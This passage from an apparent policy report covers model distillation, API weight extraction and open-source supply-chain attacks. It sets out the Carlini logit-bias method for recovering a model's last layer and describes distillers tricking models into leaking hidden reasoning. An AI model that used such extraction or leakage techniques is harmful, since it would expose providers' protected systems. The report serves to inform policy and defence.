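Developers use the same calculation to train models on books and web pages. Since the teacher picks each token with probability *p*, this loss equals the classical one on average over many samples. But each sample contains much less information. Even if a distiller asked the question about Australia 100 times, Melbourne would have about a 13% chance of never coming up.

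Distillers can manage without the percentages because they mostly want good solutions to hard problems. They can discard the bad solutions, for example by keeping only code that passes its tests. They can also use the teacher for more than answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade work against a written list of criteria. A developer can then use reinforcement learning to train the student to produce work that earns high grades. Other distillers ask the teacher for tens of thousands of new tasks for the student to practise on.

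### What the student gets

The student gains some of the teacher's ability at the kinds of task the distiller asked about. If the distiller asked only about programming, the student may gain little of the teacher's ability in medicine. The distiller does not get the teacher's weights, architecture or training data, and so still needs a capable starting model, chips and engineers.

Distillation also doesn't copy the filters that run alongside a hosted model, and a distiller has no reason to keep the teacher's refusals in the training data. Anthropic therefore expects distilled models to lack its safeguards, though the student model's developer can add others.

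Distillation also differs from weight theft in that it can work even if it is only partly completed. A distiller who collects half of the planned answers can still train a student model that may be nearly as good as the one they wanted, while a thief who gets half of a weights file cannot run the model.

### Recovering real weights through an API

Sending requests to a hosted model can sometimes reveal actual weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered weights this way from several OpenAI models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

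The method relies on the last step of a language model's calculation. By then, the model has reduced the text to a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by a large table of weights, *W*, to score each token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. In the biggest model that Carlini and colleagues tested, Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA, the scores for all 32,000 tokens depend on a hidden state of only 8,192 numbers.

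1. The attacker sends many random prompts and collects the full list of scores for each one.
2. After about *h* prompts, every new list is just a combination of earlier lists. The point at which this happens reveals *h*, and with it the width of the model.
3. A standard technique for breaking down tables of numbers, singular value decomposition, then recovers *W*, except that an unknown *h*-by-*h* table still scrambles its columns.

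No commercial API returned the scores of every token, but OpenAI's API reported the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise any token's score with a setting called logit bias. The researchers raised four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed token for comparison, and repeated this until they had covered the whole vocabulary.

The researchers recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. For two versions of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the hidden dimension, *h*, and kept its value secret at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the full layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

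Without permission, this would have been weight theft on a small scale. But one layer can't be used as a model on its own. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, that layer contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. Distillation, by contrast, gives the distiller a working model but none of the teacher's weights.

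The paper suggested defences such as removing logit bias, forbidding its use together with log probabilities, limiting the number of requests that use it, and adding noise to the scores. OpenAI and Google made similar changes to their APIs. These changes do not prevent distillation, which needs only the text of the answers.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to "free-ride" on models from OpenAI and other leading developers, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security quotes OpenAI's statement that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. At about the same time, Google complained of a single campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks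 that clone their AI models*.

Anthropic published much more detail on 23 February, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, who allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, brings the two sets of figures together.

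| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Multi-step reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

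All the companies in the table are Chinese, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Anthropic found that the distillers it described in February had bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and the timing of requests. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

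The American government has supported these accusations. On 23 April the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The memorandum, as quoted by ASIS International, alleged that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and tricked models into exposing proprietary information. It did not punish anyone, but according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised to share information and develop best practices with AI companies, help them coordinate, and "explore" ways to hold foreign distillers accountable.

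In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI developers. The agencies named six companies: the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that these companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy.

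Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before most of those American models existed, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind. They also list one of the gpt-oss models among those Moonshot allegedly used, although OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to use. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details, but they do not refute its main accusation.

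The SCSP report adds little independent evidence on the number of requests. Its main figures, at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, come from Anthropic's two disclosures. SCSP describes them as allegations by Anthropic that nobody has independently verified.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September. It argued that they had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Replies from the accused companies are harder to find. SCSP mentions a denial by Alibaba, but of a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

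### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Even if all the accusations are true, distillation could explain only a small part of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the core question.

The companies paid for millions of requests and kept replacing banned accounts, which is good evidence that distillation was valuable to them. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that it valued the newest abilities most.

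许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports a test in which Anthropic trained student models on Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, which was 8.6 points higher than the 71.8% scored with only summaries of the reasoning. But the comparison does not show how well the student would have done without any help from Claude, which matters most here.

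According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped to cut this lead to between four and six months. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have an interest in this conclusion. "Helped" could mean that distillation accounts for most of the change or very little of it.

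The gap between Chinese and American models did not simply shrink as distillation grew, which gives some reason for doubt. SCSP bases its approximate figures on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, which combines more than 50 tests. China's best model was 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and only 3 points behind in January 2025. Most of that period came before late 2024, the earliest date that the American agencies give for the campaigns. By November 2025, after roughly a year of alleged distillation, the gap had grown to about 9 points. This doesn't show that distillation failed, because American progress may have sped up in that year and the agencies may have missed earlier campaigns. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and cautions that test scores can't be used to separate these from the effects of distillation.

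The amount of data is also small compared with a model's total training data. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 26 billion, whereas developers train frontier models on trillions. This comparison probably understates the value of the answers, because the last stages of training use far less data and do a lot to turn a general model into a good programmer. Fable 5 could have influenced only the end of Kimi K3's training, because Anthropic launched it only about six weeks before the White House accused Moonshot of using it to build K3, and withdrew it for nearly three of those weeks.

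Distillation has therefore probably helped Chinese developers, especially with coding and multi-step tasks, but the public evidence does not support the agencies' claim that it is the core of their work. Just Security, which favours sanctions on the companies, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular developer. The companies' training records would settle the question. Without them, some evidence may come from how fast the companies' models improve now that American providers have made distillation harder.

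### Defences and their costs

Providers have started by checking accounts more strictly. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the categories distillers had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. These checks slow access for real students and small companies, who may have few documents to show.

Traffic detection means looking for patterns across many requests. Anthropic describes a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts probably come from a distiller. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. Some honest customers will also do this, such as a company on the day it launches a popular product.

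A third defence is to hide the model's reasoning. Several providers show customers only a summary of it, or none at all, so distillers try to trick the model into repeating the original. OpenAI has made this much harder, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If a customer edits an earlier message, the system now discards the reasoning that followed it.

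O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to supervise automated systems. A model's written reasoning is not always reliable, but it is often the first sign that a system has stopped following instructions. For example, an owner who can read an agent's reasoning might stop it before it deletes the wrong files.

In October Anthropic announced new defences that, on early evidence, had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99% (Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026)). 许 describes the main changes:

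- On the newest models, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the history of a conversation, which distillers had done to draw out hidden reasoning. Some developers have had to update their software as a result.
- A two-stage filter blocks attempts to extract reasoning, including requests to translate it into another language. It wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests.
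- Accounts that keep trying face lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has again charged for requests that its most accurate filters block.

Even a very accurate filter blocks some requests from honest customers. A business that sends 10 million harmless requests a month could have up to 10,000 of them blocked and still have to pay for them. Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue, because distillers had been paying for trillions of tokens. Providers therefore have a financial reason not to block distillers. Distillers can also move to a provider with weaker defences, so total distillation may have fallen by less than Anthropic's own figure.

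The joint advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the models they train learn less. This could work well, because a distiller who gets an obvious refusal knows to open another account. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic has already used hidden changes for a related purpose. When it launched Fable 5, it announced that it would secretly make the model less effective for some work on competing models, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions.

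Providers could catch more distillers by sharing information, since a network that spreads its requests over several companies may look harmless to each of them. Just Security reports that providers share little because their lawyers worry about antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. A July 2026 bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would give them a legal defence if they cooperate in good faith on AI security risks, according to Senator Schiff's office.

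### Whether distillation is theft

Whether the word "theft" fits depends on the owner's consent, what the distiller takes, whether that was secret, and what the owner loses.

Providers consent to answer paying customers who accept their terms, which usually forbid training competing models on the answers. A distiller who opens thousands of accounts under false names has obtained that consent by deception. Someone who signs up honestly and later trains a small model on the answers has broken a contract, which is much less serious. The fraudulent accounts are therefore the strongest argument for calling distillation theft.

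It is harder to identify what the distiller took. The provider sent the answers deliberately, and the student model's weights differ from the teacher's. Similarly, someone who learns to cook a restaurant's dishes by eating there every night has not taken the recipe book. The comparison is imperfect because a distiller can collect millions of answers in a few weeks, but that volume does not make distillation a copy of the weights.

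Secrecy depends on what the distiller collects. A provider cannot easily call an ordinary answer secret when it sells the same kind of answer to any paying customer. Hidden reasoning is different, because the provider deliberately withholds it. A distiller who tricks a model into revealing its reasoning has the weakest excuse, and trade-secret law probably has the best chance of applying in that case. Even then, the owner would have to show that the reasoning produced the rival model's abilities. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) points out that this link is hard to prove.

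The owner keeps the model and is paid for each answer. The loss is commercial, because a rival catches up sooner and can charge less. Its size depends on how good the rival's model would have been without distillation, and the public evidence isn't enough to determine that. Distillation may also reduce public safety if the student model has dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Anthropic cites the example of Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, which it accuses of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models. But that harm falls on people other than the models' owners, and it would be the same if Zhipu had developed those abilities alone.

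American developers are also in a weak position to argue that training on other people's work without permission is theft in itself. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that they face many lawsuits from writers, artists and media companies making the same complaint. The developers can fairly reply that they did not use thousands of false identities to obtain the material, but that argument makes the offence fraud rather than distillation.

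Large-scale distillation through false accounts is therefore best described as fraudulent use of a hosted model. The measures that work against it are mostly those for hosted models, such as checking accounts, monitoring requests and limiting what each answer reveals. Better security on the servers that hold the weights would not help. But if the distiller publishes the student model's weights, the danger is the same as with any other published model.

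### H.R. 8283

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283, is the main attempt in Congress to punish foreign distillers. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 15 April. The bill as introduced defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

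- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- it breaks terms of use that specifically forbid training other models on the answers

Officials may infer the purpose of queries from their volume, timing and coordination. Training that complies with the provider's terms, or that the owner has expressly authorised, is not an attack.

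The bill partly confuses distillation with weight theft. Its opening statement of Congress's views gives weights and architectures as examples of what foreign companies acquire through extraction attacks, but distillation does not yield weights, and Carlini's method yielded only one layer. The bill's operative definition depends on querying, so despite its title, the bill would do little about the theft of models. It probably does not cover a spy who breaks into a server and copies a model's weights without querying it.

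The State Department would have 180 days to identify the foreign "entities of concern" that had carried out attacks or run networks of fraudulent accounts. It would publish the attackers' names in an AI Model Extraction Attackers List. A committee of government agencies would then vote on whether to add those responsible for later attacks to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that cannot receive certain American goods and technology without a licence. The president could also freeze the assets of the companies identified and forbid Americans to do business with them.

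Being on the Entity List makes it harder for a company to buy American chips, but may not prevent it from using a hosted model, since BIS has treated such use as a service, not an export. A ban on all business with Americans would also prohibit that use, but could cause trouble for American firms that have built products on the company's open-weight models, according to Just Security.

Reports conflict on how far the bill has got. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 after a meeting on 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The committee amended the bill, so some details may differ from the text as introduced. On 10 July Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reported that the House had passed the bill, probably confusing the committee vote with a vote of the full House. That month, Maldonado (2026) mentioned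 only the committee's approval in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*. On 15 November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass the bill. There is no sign that it had become law by early December.

Supporters see the bill as a complement to the chip controls. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group, argues that China gets around those controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. This is only partly true, because training the student model also takes chips. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

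Maldonado supports the bill but criticises its reliance on terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between providers and change often, and they forbid many things that pose little danger to national security. Suppose a graduate student in Toronto trains a small translation model on a few thousand answers from an American chatbot. If the provider's terms forbid this, the student has carried out a model extraction attack under the bill. The student would also be an entity of concern, because the bill applies that term to any foreign person who carries out such an attack, even in a friendly country. An American student who did the same thing would not be one. The same project would be lawful the next day if the provider changed its terms to allow it.

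The government probably would not sanction the Canadian, and the bill does not require it to sanction anyone. The terms of service are also useful because they usually record what the owner has agreed to. But a law that can impose sanctions should not rely on officials' judgment to exclude harmless cases. Maldonado would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This would require deleting the condition about terms of use and removing the word "contractual" from the condition about access controls, because that word could bring the same terms back in.

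Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the list, since much of that evidence is likely to come from the company's American competitors. The mistakes in the September advisory make this request more persuasive. Another proposed change would explicitly protect academic research, open-source development and security testing. The Center for Data Innovation, which published Maldonado's article, has separately warned that a badly drafted law could cover ordinary academic testing of models.

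The AI Cyber Defense Act, an October 2026 bill sponsored by the Republican Pat Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides, is more cautious. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would set up a round table of government and industry on the use of AI in cyber defence. According to Johnson, NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps developers of open models.

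H.R. 8283 would punish the distillers, and Harrigan's bill would help their targets. Voluntary standards are a weak deterrent because they don't penalise a Chinese company that keeps opening false accounts. But a flawed standard is easier to correct than a mistaken sanction, and a provider that can recognise a distiller's traffic can block it without knowing which country it comes from. It would make sense for NIST to settle the definition before Congress attaches penalties to it.

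## Flaws and sabotage in open-source software

In the threats described so far, something valuable leaves the developer, whether a file of weights or millions of answers. With open-source software, the threat comes from outside code that a company brings in. Many other products share this code, and a mistake or hidden instruction in it can let an attacker into the company's machines. Keeping the code secret is not an option because it is already public.

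### An honest mistake: Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep a log of events, such as failed logins. In 2013 its volunteer developers added a feature that treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. An attacker could type such text into a login box and make Log4j download and run a program. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba recognised the danger and told the developers privately on 24 November 2021, but details of the flaw, known as Log4Shell, spread publicly around 9 December, before most users could install a fix.

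Developers had built Log4j into millions of systems, according to the official review that CISA published. Attackers exploited the flaw in Log4j less than experts had predicted, Cybersecurity Dive reports, but the clean-up took a lot of time. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on it, or about 16 years of work for one person. The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report* says that unpatched copies will probably remain in use for a decade or longer.

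### A patient insider: xz Utils

xz Utils is a free program for compressing files that most Linux systems include. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending it useful improvements. Other accounts, which were probably fake, complained that the project's overworked maintainer was too slow, and the maintainer gradually gave Jia Tan the power to publish new versions.

Jia Tan used that power in late February and on 9 March 2024 to publish two versions with a hidden way into SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. Most of the malicious code was in compressed files disguised as test data, as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains. Another part was only in the packages that users downloaded, so people who read the public source code saw nothing wrong.

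The discovery was partly luck. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024), a Microsoft engineer, describes noticing that SSH logins were using a lot of computing power and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Freund traced both to xz and raised the alarm on 29 March. According to Linux Compatible, the bad releases of xz had by then mostly reached very new or constantly updated versions of Linux, not the less frequently updated ones that most servers run. Freund thought it more likely that Jia Tan was directly involved than that someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

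### Hijacked accounts: Shai-Hulud and LiteLLM

In September 2025, the security firm Socket discovered Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm, the largest public collection of JavaScript packages. It began with one hijacked package, according to CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025). When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the programmer's own packages and spread to their users. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) counted more than 500 infected packages. The attacker remains unidentified.

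Similar worms have followed. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a worm called ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages, which together had over two billion installations a month. That figure measures the packages' popularity, and far fewer people will have installed an infected version. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) reports that such worms became ordinary during the year.

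LiteLLM is a free program that many companies use to send requests to AI models from different providers. The criminal group TeamPCP attacked it through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code. After compromising Trivy on 19 March 2026, the group obtained a key for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that TeamPCP published one malicious version at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and a second at 10:52, and that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48. They noticed it because a bug in the malware made it copy itself until their machine crashed.

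Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* reports that PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM packages after about three hours, and that LiteLLM is usually downloaded 3.4 million times a day. At that rate, there would be about 425,000 downloads in three hours, though many would have been of older, safe versions. The malware stole passwords and keys for cloud services. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that nobody would have noticed the malware without a bug in the attackers' code.

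### Why "open" means different things for code and weights

A programmer can read open-source code, find the faulty line, change it and see what the change does. Model weights are open in a weaker sense, because people can download them but can't tell by reading a trillion numbers how the model will behave, or whether its developer trained it to do something harmful when it receives a hidden signal.

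The safety of public code still depends on how carefully people examine it. The flaw in Log4j was visible in the public code for eight years. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that the attackers added the malicious code in LiteLLM to the finished packages, so it never appeared in the public source.

Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software. A software maintainer can correct one function and leave the rest of the program alone. A model's developer can train the model further and publish a new file, but can't identify which weights caused the bad behaviour, and the new training may change other behaviour as well.

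Old copies of both open-source software and open-weight models survive after a safer version is released, but people keep them for different reasons. A hospital running an old version of Log4j would want the repair but may not know it needs one. A criminal using an open-weight model with weak safeguards has every reason to keep it and ignore the safer successor. Updates therefore work fairly well against accidental flaws in code but hardly at all against the misuse of published weights. The usual defence of open-source software, that anyone can inspect and repair it, needs further argument before it applies to open-weight models.

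### How well the controls work

Patching is the only control that removes a flaw, but the people who write a patch cannot install it for everyone. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer tool that Apple and thousands of other software makers build into their products. In *There's a libcurl.dll in my system32*, Stenberg (2026) describes a request from a large American power company that had found an outdated copy of curl's code on a Windows machine. The curl team could not update the file because another application had installed it, and only that application's maker could replace it safely.

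A software bill of materials is a list of the outside code in a product. With such a list, the power company could have found out whom to ask, and the American department would probably have saved many of its 33,000 hours. But a list does not fix flaws or reveal a malicious version that nobody has discovered yet.

Pinning means asking for an exact version of a package instead of the newest. *Dune-Inspired Malware Creating Supply Chain Havoc* recommends combining this with a waiting period before each update. A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM but not the sabotaged versions of xz, which went unnoticed for about a month. Waiting also delays genuine fixes. In October 2026 attackers were already exploiting a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression component, when Zorz (2026), in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*, urged users to update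 at once. A company therefore needs someone who can tell an urgent fix from a routine update.

Signed builds come with a record, called provenance, of the source code and build system that produced a package. Users who checked such records could spot a package that an attacker had put together elsewhere. But attackers who get control of a project's own build system can obtain valid records too. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance. Automatic scanning has gaps as well. In September 2026 an already documented version of the Shai-Hulud worm got past npm's malware scanner in four package releases, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

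Good records at least limit the confusion after an attack. On 23 November 2026 an intruder ran commands on the servers of Hex.pm, which distributes packages for the Elixir and Erlang languages. *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the team compared every package with its stored checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, and matched all 23 releases from that period with log entries. The packages were intact, but the team had not logged who read the database, so it could not rule out that the intruder had taken password data.

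This evidence comes from individual incidents. It probably makes the controls look worse than they are, because attacks blocked by a control such as version pinning are rarely reported.

Paying maintainers addresses a different weakness, that a tired volunteer may hand a project to a helpful stranger, as happened with xz. Companies that depend on free code don't always see a reason to pay for it. When curl's developers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, they promised to keep supporting paying customers. Stenberg thought this might persuade worried companies to sign up, but none did. Industry has since organised some help, which Poireault (2026) describes in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

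Coordinated disclosure means telling the maintainers about a flaw privately and giving them time to repair it. The usual limit is 90 days, after which the finder publishes the details. Coordinated disclosure is harder for open-source projects than for private companies, because the repair is public code, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong.

### Who is responsible under the Cyber Resilience Act

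The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts most of the burden on manufacturers, meaning companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. A company that builds a free component into a paid product is responsible for the whole product. From December 2027 it will also have to keep a list of the product's components, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

The reporting duties have been in force since 11 September 2026. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that they cover severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026), the duties extend to products already on the market, even those the manufacturer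 no longer supports, but the manufacturer need not search old products for unknown problems.

CRA Experts' *Open source and the CRA* points out that the EU Cyber Resilience Act exempts hobbyists who earn nothing from their code. The act places lighter duties on open-source stewards than on manufacturers. Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to free software that businesses use. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline* notes that they do not face administrative fines.

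Accounts differ on whether stewards already have to report. TechTarget includes them in the September duties, while *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) mentions only manufacturers. December 2027 seems the more likely start date for stewards, because their duties are in Article 24 of the Act, which is not among the parts that took effect early.

The Act fits a case like Log4Shell well because it makes the companies that profit from a component responsible for repairing their products. It would do less against someone like Jia Tan, who could ignore it. Many companies may not be ready to comply. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law.

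### Project Glasswing and the flaws that AI finds

AI has made flaws much easier to find. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The programme began with about 50 organisations in April 2026, and Anthropic invited about 150 more in June. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the browser maker Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

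Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how many findings had reached each stage by 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
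| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some of those may be wrong.

The security company VulnCheck considers these results poor. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, only 15 of them since early September. The figures come from Anthropic's itemised ledger, which covers fewer findings than the dashboard's totals. The dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over the same two months, so maintainers were fixing flaws much faster than VulnCheck's figure suggests. Dividing the fixes by all 37,966 findings is also unfair, since maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) likewise finds that part of the criticism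 holds and part rests on a misreading of the numbers, and adds that outsiders cannot see what Anthropic's partners repair in their own products.

VulnCheck has a stronger case about severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. That is weaker evidence, because the project aims to get flaws repaired before anyone exploits them.

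Curl's experience supports both sides. In November Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. But the same service had earlier found one of curl's worst flaws in years, which in rare conditions could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine.

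### The burden on maintainers

A model may now find a flaw in a few minutes, but a person still has to judge the report, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports because so many people were submitting worthless ones written by AI. The reports then became better and more numerous, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *High-Quality Chaos*. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, according to figures from Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Good reports strain the team more than bad ones because the team cannot responsibly dismiss them.

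Other projects have copied curl's month off. The volunteers who catalogue vulnerabilities for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused their work from 17 September to 6 October. They still published 34 vulnerabilities that September, their highest monthly total so far, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026).

Since 26 October curl has handled minor and moderate vulnerabilities in public, so that more people can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, and keeps only the serious ones private.

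### AI-assisted attacks

Attackers benefit from the same abilities. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. If so, a flaw that used to stay secret until the official announcement may now stay secret only until the fix appears in the public code.

Stenberg reports that as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, security researchers already use AI models to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. Attackers could do the same.

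Defenders should eventually gain more from AI than attackers, because fixing a flaw protects everyone who installs the update. For now, models find flaws faster than people fix them. Which side has the advantage will probably depend less on who has the best model than on how quickly maintainers can write fixes and users can install them.

### What restrictions on models would do

Limits on AI models would not fix flaws in existing code, and both Log4Shell and the sabotage of xz happened before any model could find and exploit serious flaws on its own. Limits could still slow down unskilled attackers, which would help while maintainers work through their backlog. But this works only if those attackers have no good substitute for the restricted models, and GLM-5.3 is already free to download.

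Badly designed limits would also hurt defenders, who need to find the same flaws as attackers. An earlier export rule on hacking software had the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic has tried to separate defenders from attackers by running scans with its strongest model and giving customers only the results. That is possible with a hosted model but not with published weights. Anthropic is also giving $35 million in credits for open-source security work, but if people use them only to find more flaws, the credits will add to maintainers' workload.

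### The removal of Russian Linux maintainers

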